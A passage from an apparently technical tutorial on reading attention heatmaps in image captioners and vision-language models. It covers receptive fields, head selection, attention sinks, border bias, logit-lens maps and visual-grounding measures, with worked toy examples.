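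Both teams measured gradients, which describe the effect of very small changes to the pixels. In *ParseNet*, Liu, Rabinovich and Berg (2015) instead slid a patch of random noise across the image and recorded when a feature changed. Their VGG-based network had a window 404 pixels wide, but the region that affected the feature covered barely a quarter of the image.

These results don't extend to every convolutional encoder. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) compares two networks on images 1,024 pixels wide. In ResNet-101, 99 per cent of the measured contribution came from 23.4 per cent of the image area, while in RepLKNet-31, whose filters are up to 31 positions wide, the same share came from 98.6 per cent of the area. The bell curve is also an average over many images. Kim and colleagues note that the pattern for a single image is sparse and depends on the image.

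### What a bright square can still tell

Because the pixels near the centre of a cell's view influence it most, a bright square can reasonably be read as a rough location, at a scale of several cells. If a dog fills a third of the photograph and the bright area lies well inside it, most of the influence probably came from the dog. But if a ball lies 30 pixels from the dog's paw, a bright cell on the paw is little help in telling which of the two mattered.

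*Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (Long, Zhang and Darrell, 2014) provides the best evidence for a more precise reading. Long, Zhang and Darrell used an image classifier with five convolutional layers, the last of which had windows 163 pixels wide. They replaced each 16 × 16 patch of a photograph with patches that had similar features, and a cat's eyes and nose were still recognisable in the right places. They also trained simple classifiers to name a marked body or object part from the feature vector nearest to it. The fourth layer's features gave an average accuracy of 56 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the best version of SIFT, a hand-designed description of local image patches. The features therefore carried mostly local information, despite their large windows.

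VGG-19 has sixteen convolutional layers, and nothing in its training forces a cell's features to represent the image at that cell's location. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) contrasts such classifiers with networks that learn to label every pixel, where the training data tie each position to its surroundings. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) reports that the features from a single position in the higher layers of ResNet-50 were enough to classify the whole image well. This may be partly because large objects cover many cells, but it is also consistent with cells carrying information from elsewhere in the image.

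Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, test this dependence directly in classifiers that compare image parts with stored examples. They change only the pixels outside the highlighted box, choosing the changes that most weaken the match inside it. The match falls by 75 per cent in one of their examples, and the highlighted box moves in another. The test shows how much a cell can depend on distant pixels, but it doesn't measure the usual dependence because the changes are chosen to weaken the match.

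The effective receptive field also affects how to judge the blur in published heatmaps. Luo and colleagues point out that Xu and colleagues assumed a Gaussian without justification. Luo and colleagues' analysis supports a Gaussian shape, but a filter that matched the VGG-19 estimate would need a standard deviation of nearly two cells. That is twice the width that merged two separate peaks in the five-cell example, and it would blur the highlights in most maps into one broad bright area.

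### 14 × 14 and 7 × 7 cells

The standard ResNet encoder halves the image's resolution once more than the VGG-19 encoder does, which leaves a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, or 2 per cent of the input, compared with 0.5 per cent for a cell on VGG-19's 14 × 14 grid.

Two peaks in the same row look separate only if a dimmer cell lies between them, so their centres must be at least 32 pixels apart on the finer grid and 64 on the coarser one. These distances are 60 and 120 pixels in the 640 × 480 photograph from the cropping example. A frisbee 20 pixels across in the network's input would fill less than a third of a cell in the 7 × 7 grid, so even a perfectly placed peak would mostly cover its surroundings. Lu and colleagues attribute their model's weak localisation of small objects to the coarse grid and suggest a larger feature map.

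A larger input image adds detail to the map, while enlarging the finished map adds no real detail. *Exploiting Local Features from Deep Networks for Image Retrieval* (2015) applied one layer of a network to an image at two sizes. The smaller version gave a 7 × 7 grid and the larger gave a 14 × 14 grid, whose features described smaller parts of the scene. Features from an earlier layer also form a finer grid with smaller windows, but they tend to describe shapes and textures more than whole objects.

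### Where, but not which features

An attention weight multiplies all the numbers in a cell's feature vector by the same amount. In the 2 × 2 example, the cell with the dog's legs in the grass had the vector (1, 1), so with a weight of 0.332 it contributed 0.332 for grass and 0.332 for fur. The maps for "red" and "shirt" could be identical even if the decoder relied on different numbers from the same cells.

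*SCA-CNN* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) added a second set of weights, for the channels. A channel consists of the values at one position in the feature vector across all the grid cells, and VGG-19's feature vectors have 512 positions. In the version that generally did slightly better, the model averages each channel over the grid. A small network combines these averages with the decoder's hidden state, and a softmax turns the result into one weight per channel. The model multiplies each channel by its weight, then uses the adjusted features to compute the usual weights over the cells.

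For each word, the figure by Chen and colleagues shows the attention map, a histogram of the channel weights and the two channels with the highest weights. It also shows five training images that strongly activate a channel, which suggest what that channel responds to. For "umbrella", they describe the highly weighted channels as responding to umbrellas, sticks and round shapes.

This display shows more than an ordinary heatmap, but five images are weak evidence for what a channel represents, and the other 510 channels may together count for more than the two shown. The model also weights cells and channels separately and multiplies the two weights, so it can't take colour from the shirt and shape from the ball. Chen and colleagues chose this design because a separate weight for every channel in every cell would need too much memory.

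Chen and colleagues' caption scores suggest that choosing features can matter more than choosing locations. On COCO with ResNet-152, BLEU-4 was 28.3 with weights over cells only, 29.5 with weights over channels only and 30.4 with both. With VGG-19 the scores were 28.2, 27.3 and 28.1, so the channel weights did not help there. They attribute the difference between the networks to ResNet's 2,048 channels, but its coarser grid could also have contributed. They also argue that attention over cells has little effect in the last layer, because the receptive fields are so large and similar.

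### A peak beside the object

A decoder can get clearer information about an object from a neighboring cell than from the object's own cell. In a hypothetical photo of a dog leaping for a frisbee over a lawn, the dog's muzzle fills one cell, the frisbee fills the next cell to the right, and the cells beyond contain only grass. One channel responds to frisbees and another to dogs. Each channel has a value of 1 at its object and fades with distance according to the VGG-19 estimate, with a standard deviation of 30 pixels.

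The caption so far is "a dog leaping for a". Since it already mentions the dog, suppose the attention score is the frisbee channel minus the dog channel.

| Cell | Frisbee channel | Dog channel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | 0.87 | 1.00 | −0.13 |
| Frisbee | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| First grass cell | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Second grass cell | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Third grass cell | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

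The map for "frisbee" peaks on the grass, because the frisbee signal is still strong there and the dog signal has faded more. A viewer would conclude that the model had not detected the frisbee, but the signal the decoder used came from the frisbee's pixels. Painting over the frisbee would remove that signal from every cell, while painting over the grass where the map peaks would leave it intact.

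## Drawing the map for a transformer

In the frisbee example, information about an object reached the neighbouring cells, so a decoder could read it there. Every layer of a transformer passes information between positions like this, and the information can travel across the whole image. A transformer also computes hundreds of maps for each word, so anyone drawing a single heatmap must first select or combine them.

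### Visual tokens and 1,024 maps

Current vision-language models take an image and text as input and generate text. A vision transformer cuts the image into a grid of square patches and outputs one vector per patch. A small adapter converts these vectors into visual tokens, which take the place of grid cells. The language model processes the visual tokens and the text tokens as one sequence.

Each layer of the language model has several attention heads, which compute attention in parallel with their own learned matrices. Within a head, every token has a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector. The weight that token i gives to token j is

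αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the key vectors. The head adds up the value vectors in proportion to these weights, much as the 2015 decoder added up feature vectors. A rule called the causal mask restricts j and m to token i itself and the tokens before it.

LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model used in many of the studies below, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each and represents an image as a 24 × 24 grid of visual tokens. For each token it writes, every head produces a map with one weight per visual token, which gives 1,024 maps of 576 weights each. A ten-token caption therefore has 10,240 maps, compared with ten for a ten-word caption in the 2015 model.

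Extracting one of them takes a few lines, once the finished caption has gone through the model again:

```
A    = attention[layer][head]       # one row and one column per token
row  = position just before the word
cols = positions of the visual tokens
grid = reshape(A[row, cols], 24, 24)
print sum(grid)                     # share of attention on the image
```

Each row of attention weights sums to 1 over the whole sequence, which includes the instructions and the words already written as well as the image. The image's share may be small, and rescaling each map separately hides this, so each map should have the total weight on the image printed below it.

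A visual token still has a fixed place in the grid, but Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, point out that the vision transformer processes all patches jointly. In a standard vision transformer, each patch can use information from every other patch from the first layer onwards. The receptive field of every visual token is therefore the whole image, compared with an average of 65 per cent of the image for the VGG-19 cells. Inside the language model, visual tokens also attend to the tokens before them. A bright square on the map therefore shows a token's position, but the information in that token may have come from elsewhere.

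### Which row belongs to the word

A transformer predicts each token from the vector at the position before it. In "a brown dog", the attention that leads to "dog" is in the row for "brown". The model computes the row for "dog" only after it has chosen that word, and uses it to predict the next one. The row for "dog" may give a more plausible map, because its query vector already encodes "dog", but it cannot explain why the model chose the word.

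Chen, Tan and Shen (2026), in *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs*, put the target word directly after the image in the prompt instead of taking it from a caption. They read the map from that word's attention row, so earlier words of an answer cannot influence it. In their example of such influence, the map for "neck" in "duck neck" highlights the wing. Their method shows which region the model associates with a given word, but not what the model attended to when it wrote that word in a caption.

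### Averaging the heads or choosing a layer

Averaging all the maps avoids having to choose among them, but it weights every head equally. Suppose three heads each put a weight of 0.30 on a visual token showing a dog, while fifty heads each put 0.10 on a patch of bare wall. In the average over 1,024 heads, the dog's token receives 3 × 0.30 / 1,024 = 0.0009 from these heads. The wall receives 50 × 0.10 / 1,024 = 0.0049, more than five times as much.

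In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) saw a similar effect in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The average map was sparse and noisy, although some individual heads clearly marked the object. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, however, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) show examples in which the average over all heads is bright on the right object. They measured attention while the model was writing its answer, whereas Kang and colleagues measured it at the end of the prompt.

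Researchers who use a single layer disagree about which one. Chen, Tan and Shen average the heads of the last layer. Shukla and Kira (2026) work with middle layers in *SAGE*, where they measured how well each layer's maps for object words overlapped with the marked objects in 500 COCO photographs.

The best layer may also depend on the task. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Cropping*, ran models on the same image with and without the question and measured how much the attention in each layer changed. For questions about whether an object was present, the change peaked sharply in the middle layers. For questions about relations and causes, it was spread more widely and generally higher in the later layers. A caption mixes both kinds of content, so the best layer for mapping the word "dog" may not be the best for "waiting".

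Researchers who search all the layers for the best-looking map will almost certainly find one that peaks on the object, even if the maps are random. If the object covers a fifth of the image and each of 32 maps peaks at a random place, the chance that at least one peak hits the object is 1 − 0.8³², or 99.9 per cent. The true figure is lower because real layers are not independent, but researchers still have to choose the layer using other photographs first.

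### Multiplying attention through the layers

A map from one layer misses indirect routes from the image to the predicted word. For example, the position that predicts "dog" may attend in layer 20 to the position of an earlier word, which received information from the dog's patches in layer 10. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced attention rollout to include such routes.

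Rollout first averages the heads of a layer into one matrix A. Each layer also has a residual connection, which carries a token's own vector past the attention step unchanged. To represent it, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) gives the usual mixture with the identity matrix I:

Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

Multiplying these matrices from the first layer to the last gives each token's estimated dependence on every input token.

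In a model with a causal mask, the multiplication can produce a map that reflects the order of the tokens. For example, a hypothetical sequence has a dog patch, a grass patch and a word, in that order, with the same attention in every layer. The dog patch can attend only to itself. The grass patch divides its attention equally between the dog patch and itself. The word gives 0.2 of its attention to the dog patch, 0.6 to the grass patch and 0.2 to itself.

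| The word's weights | Dog patch | Grass patch | Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in each layer | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| Rollout over 2 layers | 0.235 | 0.405 | 0.360 |
| Rollout over 8 layers | 0.817 | 0.167 | 0.017 |
| Rollout over 32 layers | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 |

The word attends to the grass three times as much as to the dog in every layer, but rollout assigns nearly all the weight to the dog patch because that patch comes first. Weight that reaches the first token stays there. In a real model the first token is usually text, so rollout would assign much of the weight to that token instead of the image.

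*AtMan* (2023) tried rollout on a model that generates text and found large artefacts at the last two image patches, which it tentatively attributed to the causal mask. In the toy example, rollout favours the opposite end of the image, so the mask may distort rollout in more than one way. On photographs with marked objects, rollout reached a mean average precision of 43.6, against 65.5 for AtMan's method, which alters the attention and records how the output changes. Chen, Tan and Shen tested rollout over the last three layers of Qwen2-VL-7B on photographs with marked object parts. They found that 2.5 per cent of the map's total fell on the right part, compared with 3.6 to 9.7 per cent for the other methods.

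Rollout suited its original use better, in models that classify their input and have no causal mask. Even there, it ignores the value vectors, so a heavily weighted token counts fully even if it contributes almost nothing. It also assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the result as a description of rollout's approximation, not of how the hidden states evolve.

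### Keeping the heads that locate objects

Kang and colleagues looked for the few heads that consistently mark the object a phrase refers to, instead of combining all the heads. They gave models a photograph with a phrase such as "third from right" and took the attention from the last token of the phrase. They applied two criteria to 1,000 such pairs from RefCOCO, a dataset of phrases that each refer to one marked object.

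The first criterion is the share of a head's attention that falls on the image. Most heads have a low share, and the cut-off for LLaVA-1.5-7B was 0.24. The second is spatial entropy, which measures how scattered a map is. The procedure marks every visual token with an above-average weight, groups adjacent marked tokens into patches and computes

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the marked tokens that belong to patch i. One connected patch gives 0, and four patches of equal size give 1.39. For each image, the ten remaining heads with the lowest entropy receive a vote, and the heads with the most votes over all images become the "localization heads".

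Kang and colleagues located objects using the maps of only three heads. They smoothed the maps, added them together and drew a box around the bright area. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, 87.2 per cent of the boxes on RefCOCO's validation set matched the object's marked box, meaning that the area the two boxes shared was at least half of the area they covered together. Shikra-13B, which its developers had trained to output boxes, reached 87.8 per cent. In a related test on ten models, the average score for outlining the object was 64.5 with one head, 67.1 with three and 58.9 with five.

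Low entropy alone would not have identified these heads, because a compact spot of attention can fall on a blank wall as easily as on a dog. Selecting heads by entropy alone reduced the share of matching boxes to 31.3 per cent, and selecting by image attention alone reduced it to 23.9 per cent. Choosing the three best heads separately for each image gave 67.4 per cent. It is therefore better to choose the heads for a figure once, on separate photographs, and use them for every map.

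Locating a phrase accurately is not enough to explain a caption. The prompt in these tests already names the object, whereas a captioning model has to pick it out. Kang and colleagues also selected heads by the shape of their maps and did not test whether the model needed those heads.

### Whether the model needs the selected heads

Park and colleagues added that test. Their models had to write the coordinates of a box around the object that a phrase described. The researchers scored each head by its attention from the answer's tokens to the visual tokens inside the correct box, averaged over 200 examples. They then disabled the 20 highest-scoring heads (about 1.7 to 2.6 per cent of all heads), which they call visual retrieval heads.

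Disabling the retrieval heads lowered box accuracy by up to 80 percentage points across eleven models. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it dropped to about 7 per cent, compared with 86 per cent when 20 random heads were disabled. The model still wrote boxes in the correct format but put them in the wrong place. Disabling localisation heads reduced box accuracy less than disabling retrieval heads did. On seven benchmarks with questions about colours, counts and spatial relations, disabling the retrieval heads lowered four models' scores by between 9 and 41 points, while disabling random heads changed them by less than 5 points either way.

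One random set is a weak comparison, however. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, compared selected heads with many random sets drawn from the same layers. They selected twelve sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, varying the type of question, the images used for selection and the tokens from which they read attention. Sets selected using two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 heads. The median overlap was 84 heads when the images changed, 55 when the type of question changed and 49 when the tokens changed.

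Kadir and Sonntag tested whether the model needed a given set of heads by blocking those heads from attending to the image during multiple-choice questions about photographs. They measured the drop in the correct answer's probability and subtracted the drop on an unrelated photograph. The two sets with the clearest effects were selected using attention from the words of requests such as "Find the truck". They scored 0.116 and 0.126, 17 to 19 standard deviations above the mean of 250 random sets. Sets selected using attention from the last token of the prompt did no better than random ones in this model. The 100 heads with the most attention on the image scored −0.002, so a large share of attention on the image does not show that the model needs a head.

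Kadir and Sonntag also forced the heads to attend to a chosen region and checked whether the answer changed to match it. No selected set of heads steered the answer better than the random sets it was compared with. Scores for single random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so a comparison with only one of them could have supported almost any conclusion. The test used one very strong setting, and a small trial at a weaker one suggests that some selected sets may do better than random sets there.

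Park and colleagues got the best results by reading attention from the tokens of the answer, while Kadir and Sonntag got theirs from the words of the request. The difference may come from the tasks, since a box takes many tokens to write and a multiple-choice answer takes one letter. Neither result settles which heads matter for captions. But a figure's legend should at least name the layer, the heads, the row and the data used to select the heads, because a different choice can replace half of them.

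### Attention sinks

Some visual tokens receive high weights whatever the word. *See What You Are Told*, a second paper by Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), shows maps from LLaVA-1.5-7B in which the same few patches are bright for "knife" and for "cup", although those patches contain neither object. Language models have similar tokens, called attention sinks, such as the marker at the start of the text. Shukla and Kira explain that a head's weights must sum to 1, so attention that isn't useful elsewhere still has to go to some token.

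Kang and colleagues identified the visual sinks by their hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. A sink's vector has extremely large values at a few fixed positions, the same ones as in the vector for the start-of-text marker. For the language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, these are positions 1415 and 2533. The researchers divided each vector by its root mean square, took the larger absolute value at the two positions, and counted a result of 20 or more as a sink. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, a value of 20 means that one number supplies about a tenth of the squared length.

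When the researchers blocked attention from text tokens to the visual sinks, the model's scores barely changed, while blocking the same number of random visual tokens lowered them markedly. The attention-weighted vectors that the sinks added to the text tokens were also much smaller than those from other visual tokens. A sink therefore behaves much like the sky cell in the 2 × 2 example.

In a heatmap, sinks look like strong evidence. Most of them lie in the background, so a viewer might conclude that the model wrote "cup" because of a patch of tablecloth. Sinks also dim the rest of the map. If a sink has a weight of 0.20 and the cup's tokens have 0.02 each, the cup appears at a tenth of full brightness.

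The cleanest way to correct a figure is to identify the attention sinks by their hidden states, leave their squares blank and set the brightness scale from the remaining tokens. The legend can then give the share of attention that the blank squares received. This method requires access to the hidden states and knowing which positions to check in the language model.

Two other methods subtract a second map. Zhu and colleagues subtract the map that the model produces without the question and set negative results to zero, which cancels any spot present in both maps. Chen, Tan and Shen subtract the average map of the two special tokens next to the target word, assuming these tokens carry no meaning of their own. Both methods can erase real evidence. If the dog's patch gets 0.05 both with and without the question, the difference is zero, even if the model relied on that patch. The first method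 is also less suited to captioning, because a prompt such as "Describe the image" doesn't mention an object whose effect the subtraction could isolate.

Kang and colleagues also moved attention from the sinks to other visual tokens inside the model. This improved the model's answers when they changed only selected heads, but every benchmark score in their comparison fell to zero when they changed all heads. A map drawn after such a change describes the altered model, so it cannot be used as a cleaner map of the original model's attention.

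### The bias towards the border

Berger and colleagues found that attention also favours the edge of the image. They gave four models 1,800 pairs of images and questions and recorded how much attention each patch received. They then divided the outermost ring's share of the attention by its share of the patches. A result of 1 means the ring receives attention in proportion to its number of patches.

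| | Most favoured patch | Rest of the image | Border ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions marked by people | 1.87 (away from the border) | 1.14 | 0.53 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 2.29 (bottom left) | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6.64 (top left) | 0.92 | 1.20 |
| Nemotron-Omni | 3.86 (top right) | 0.87 | 1.43 |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 7.79 (top right) | 0.82 | 1.50 |

On a 24 × 24 grid, the outermost ring has 92 of the 576 tokens, or 16 per cent. If those tokens received 1.50 times the average attention per token, the ring would receive 24 per cent of the attention on the image. The bias is strongest in single corner patches, and Berger and colleagues describe the corner peaks in Qwen3-VL-8B as sinks.

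A bright corner is therefore weak evidence that the model used what the image shows there. Averaging the maps from the same heads over a few hundred unrelated photographs shows which places are bright regardless of content. With this average printed next to the map for "dog", the reader can see whether a bright spot at the edge is unusual. The ratios in the table describe attention overall, so a particular head may have a stronger bias or none.

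### Maps from the visual tokens themselves

Attention maps show which positions a text token draws information from. Another kind of map tests what each visual token has come to represent, using the unembedding matrix U instead of attention weights. The model normally applies U to the last vector in the sequence to score every entry in its vocabulary. Each row Uₜ is the vector for entry t.

The logit lens instead applies the matrix to a visual token's vector h and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax. In *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) use the probability of "cat" at each visual token as a map for "cat". They found that these maps often work poorly in models newer than LLaVA, such as Qwen2.5-VL.

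One reason is that the length of h affects the result. In a follow-up paper, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models*, propose angular relevance, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

R(t, h) = (Uₜ · h) / (‖Uₜ‖ ‖h‖)

Doubling the length of h does not change this value. For example, suppose an invented two-word vocabulary has the vector (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "sofa".

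| Visual token | Vector h | Logit lens for "cat" | Angular relevance for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the cat | (2, 1) | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Background, very long vector | (12, 10) | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The logit lens ranks the background higher because the softmax depends on the difference between the scores, and the background's long vector magnifies that difference. Angular relevance ranks the cat higher because the cat's vector points more directly towards "cat". Softmax probabilities also sum to one, so a high probability for a related word such as "kitten" lowers the probability for "cat".

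On RefCOCO's validation set with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, outlines from angular relevance scored 66.2 for overlap with the marked object, against 63.2 for the logit lens. On a second dataset with a wider range of objects, the scores were 36.9 and 28.8. When a separate segmentation model refined the outlines, angular relevance on LLaVA-1.5-7B reached 75.1 on RefCOCO, close to the 74.2 that Kang and colleagues achieved with three localisation heads and an earlier version of the segmentation model.

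Neither kind of map describes the step at which the model wrote the word. If the image comes before all the text, the causal mask prevents the visual tokens from attending to the caption. The map for "dog" is then the same for the first and second "dog" in a caption, and it can be drawn even if the model never writes the word. Angular relevance also averages the vectors of the content words in a phrase, so "the dog left of the man" and "the man left of the dog" give identical maps. An attention map can differ in all these cases because it depends on the text so far.

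Esmaeilkhani and Latecki describe their maps as more faithful than attention maps. In a form of deletion test, they replaced the patches ranked highest by angular relevance with an average patch. The model's accuracy in locating objects fell from 91.8 to 77.4 per cent, compared with 87.6 per cent when they replaced random patches instead. The model therefore needed the highest-ranked patches, but the test did not include the patches with the most attention, so it cannot show which map is more faithful.

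## How much the image counted for each word

The attention weights in the 2015 captioner sum to 1 for every word, so its map for "of" can look as convincing as its map for "dog". The weights don't measure how much the attended features influenced the choice of a word, but some captioners compute a separate number for this at every step.

### A gate on the context vector

The soft version of the model by Xu and colleagues multiplies the context vector by a gate β:

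βₜ = σ(f(hₜ₋₁))

zₜ = βₜ Σᵢ αₜᵢ aᵢ

The learned function f turns the hidden state into one number, and the logistic function σ maps that number to a value between 0 and 1. In the 2 × 2 example, the context vector was (1.53, 0.40). A gate of 0.9 changes it to (1.38, 0.36), and a gate of 0.1 changes it to (0.15, 0.04), but the heatmap stays the same.

The gate depends only on the hidden state from before the current attention step, so it can close because the caption so far suggests that "of" comes next, but not because the attended cells contain nothing useful. Xu and colleagues noticed that the attention weights emphasized objects more when the model included the gate. This may be because the decoder could shrink the context vector for "of" instead of having to find harmless cells to attend to.

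### The visual sentinel

Lu and colleagues gave their decoder an alternative to the image features. Their visual sentinel is a vector taken from the LSTM's memory cell mₜ, which stores information from earlier steps:

gₜ = σ(Wₓ xₜ + Wₕ hₜ₋₁)

sₜ = gₜ ⊙ tanh(mₜ)

Here xₜ is the LSTM's current input, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. The LSTM computes its hidden state from the same memory in the same way but with a different gate, so the sentinel is a second vector drawn from what the decoder already has in memory.

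The sentinel competes with the grid cells for attention. It receives a score from the same kind of formula, with the same v and U as the cells but its own matrix Wₛ:

eₛ = v · tanh(Wₛ sₜ + U hₜ)

The sentinel is the text entry among the model's 50 attention weights, and its weight is

βₜ = exp(eₛ) / (exp(eₛ) + Σₖ exp(eₜₖ))

and the decoder receives the mixture

ẑₜ = βₜ sₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ

where zₜ is the ordinary context vector, computed with weights that sum to 1 over the cells. The output layer adds the hidden state to ẑₜ and turns the sum into word probabilities. Lu and colleagues call 1 − β the visual grounding probability.

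The symbol β has opposite meanings in the two papers. A value near 1 keeps the attended image features at full strength in the 2015 model but almost removes them in the sentinel model.

The name "probability" is also a little misleading, because the decoder always mixes the image and the sentinel rather than choosing between them. The value 1 − β is the cells' share of the attention. Its neutral value is 0.98, not 0.5, because 49 of the 50 entries are cells and would together get 49/50 of the attention if all the scores were equal.

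### One map with two values of β

Suppose the decoder in the 2 × 2 example has written "a dog on the" and its sentinel is (0.20, 1.00). The second value, for grass, is high because "grass" often follows such a phrase. The map still peaks on the dog's head.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding probability, 1 − β | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weight on the dog's head | 0.541 | 0.060 |
| Weight on the dog's legs in grass | 0.299 | 0.033 |
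| Weight on the sky, and on the bare grass | 0.030 each | 0.003 each |
| Weight on the sentinel | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| Mixture ẑ (fur, grass) | (1.40, 0.46) | (0.33, 0.94) |

The mixture favours "dog" when β = 0.1 and "grass" when β = 0.9. In the second case, nearly all of the value for "grass" comes from the sentinel.

This difference is visible if the maps show the cells' raw weights, which sum to 1 − β, on one shared brightness scale. Stretching each map's brightness separately would hide it. On the shared scale, the dog's head is nine times as bright in the first map as in the second. For the 2015 model, multiplying each map by its gate has the same effect.

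A map can still be dim either because the grounding probability is low or because attention is spread across the grid. On a 7 × 7 grid, a sharp map with a peak of 0.20 and a grounding probability of 0.1 has a brightest cell of 0.02, and so does a flat map with a grounding probability of 0.98. A short bar under each word, with its length set by the grounding probability, 1 − β, distinguishes the two cases. Lu and colleagues also show this probability for each word alongside its map.

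### Which words drew on the image

In Lu and colleagues' example captions, the visual grounding probability is above 0.9 for "red", "rose", "doughnuts", "woman" and "snowboard". They also averaged this probability for each vocabulary word over all the captions containing it. Words for objects, attributes and numbers ranked high, while "the", "of" and "to" ranked low. Words such as "crossing" and "during" fell in between.

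The value also depends on context. It is usually high for "a" at the start of a caption, where the decoder needs the image to determine whether there is one object or several, and much lower for "a" in "on a table". It is fairly low for "phone", even though a phone is a visible object, because "phone" is already likely after "cell".

A word's score also depends on the training data. When the researchers ranked the words that their COCO and Flickr30k models shared, the rank correlation was 0.483, where 1 would mean identical rankings. "Sheep" and "railing" scored high only on COCO, and "hair" and "run" only on Flickr30k. A list of "visual words" from one model is therefore a poor guide to another.

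Without the sentinel, the decoder still has to spread its attention for "of" over the cells. In the maps Lu and colleagues show for several photographs, this attention goes to the corners and edges. They argue that such maps send a noisy training signal through the attention mechanism, and that a low grounding probability limits that signal. Adding the sentinel raised CIDEr, a score for similarity to human captions, from 1.029 to 1.085 on COCO.

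In *Knowing When to Look For What and Where*, Ghanimifard and Dobnik ran a released version of the model on 40,736 COCO images. They found a much less sharp split between visual and non-visual words than these examples suggest.

| Part of speech | Number of words | Mean 1 − β | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 1,882 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Nouns | 134,332 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Adjectives | 23,670 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
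| Determiners, such as "a" | 96,641 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Verbs | 38,381 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Prepositions, such as "on" | 64,332 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Pronouns | 2,347 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Particles | 6,462 | 0.52 | 0.21 |

The gap between nouns and determiners is 0.05, less than half the standard deviation within either group, so many occurrences of "a" must score higher than the average noun. Even for prepositions, the image cells received more than half of the attention on average.

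Prepositions also show that a word with a low value can still describe something visible. A photograph shows whether a cat is under or on a table, but in phrases with "on", the preposition averaged 0.68, compared with 0.81 for the noun before it and 0.75 for the noun after it. Ghanimifard and Dobnik attribute such gaps to the image features, which identify objects but don't represent their relative positions. On that account, the decoder relies on the text for information the features lack.

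### What a low value leaves open

A low 1 − β means that the cells attended for this word made up a small share of the mixture. It does not prove that the decoder predicted the word without the image, because image information can still reach the decoder in two other ways.

Image information can also reach the output layer by two routes that the map doesn't show, through the sentinel and through the hidden state. In the model of Lu and colleagues, the LSTM input xₜ consists of the latest word and a vector computed from the average of all 49 cells. This global image vector enters the memory at every step, and the sentinel is computed from that memory. The hidden state also carries the global vector, and it goes straight to the output layer even if β is 1.

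In the 2015 model, earlier attention maps affect the hidden state used to predict later words. According to the sentinel model's equations, its context vector goes only to the output layer, so features attended to for "dog" can influence later words only through the word they helped to select.

A global image vector can be enough to make words depend on the photograph. Tanti, Gatt and Camilleri (2018), in *Quantifying the amount of visual information used by neural caption generators*, tested four captioners that had no attention and received the photograph as a single vector. One design took in this vector with every word, much as the sentinel model does. The researchers ran each captioner on its own captions again with a very different photograph and measured how much the word probabilities changed. In all four designs, the changes peaked at positions where most words were nouns, although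 they were smallest in the design that received the vector with every word.

If β were always 1, the sentinel model would work much like that design. The result shows that the route can carry information about objects, but it does not show that a decoder with attention uses it heavily. Replacing only the global vector, at words where 1 − β is low, would test this directly.

A high 1 − β doesn't prove that a word depended on the image either, because the earlier words may already have made it almost certain, as with "sign" after "a red stop".

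### Comparing the word with and without the image

To measure dependence more directly, one can give the model the same words twice, once with the image and once without it, and compare the probability of the next word:

Δₜ = log p(wₜ | image, earlier words) − log p(wₜ | earlier words)

The table uses invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Caption so far | Next word | With image | Without image | Δ |
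|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | "dog" | 0.40 | 0.02 | 3.00 |
| "a group" | "of" | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| "a man talking on a cell" | "phone" | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| "a man eating with a" | "fork" | 0.10 | 0.30 | −1.10 |

The value for "phone" is small because the earlier words are held fixed. The image may have had a large effect one step earlier, when the model generated "cell". The negative value for "fork" means the image made the word less likely, which could happen if the man is eating with a spoon.

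*A Grounded Typology of Word Classes* (Haley, Goldwater and Ponti, 2024) applied this measure to captions in 30 languages, using the transformer captioner PaliGemma. Nouns depended on the image most, followed by adjectives and then verbs. Function words generally scored lower, but most classes of them still scored above zero, with conjunctions the main exception. The measure also reflects how surprising a word is. "Zebra" scored higher on average than "woman", although both name visible things, because a reader without the image would rarely expect a zebra.

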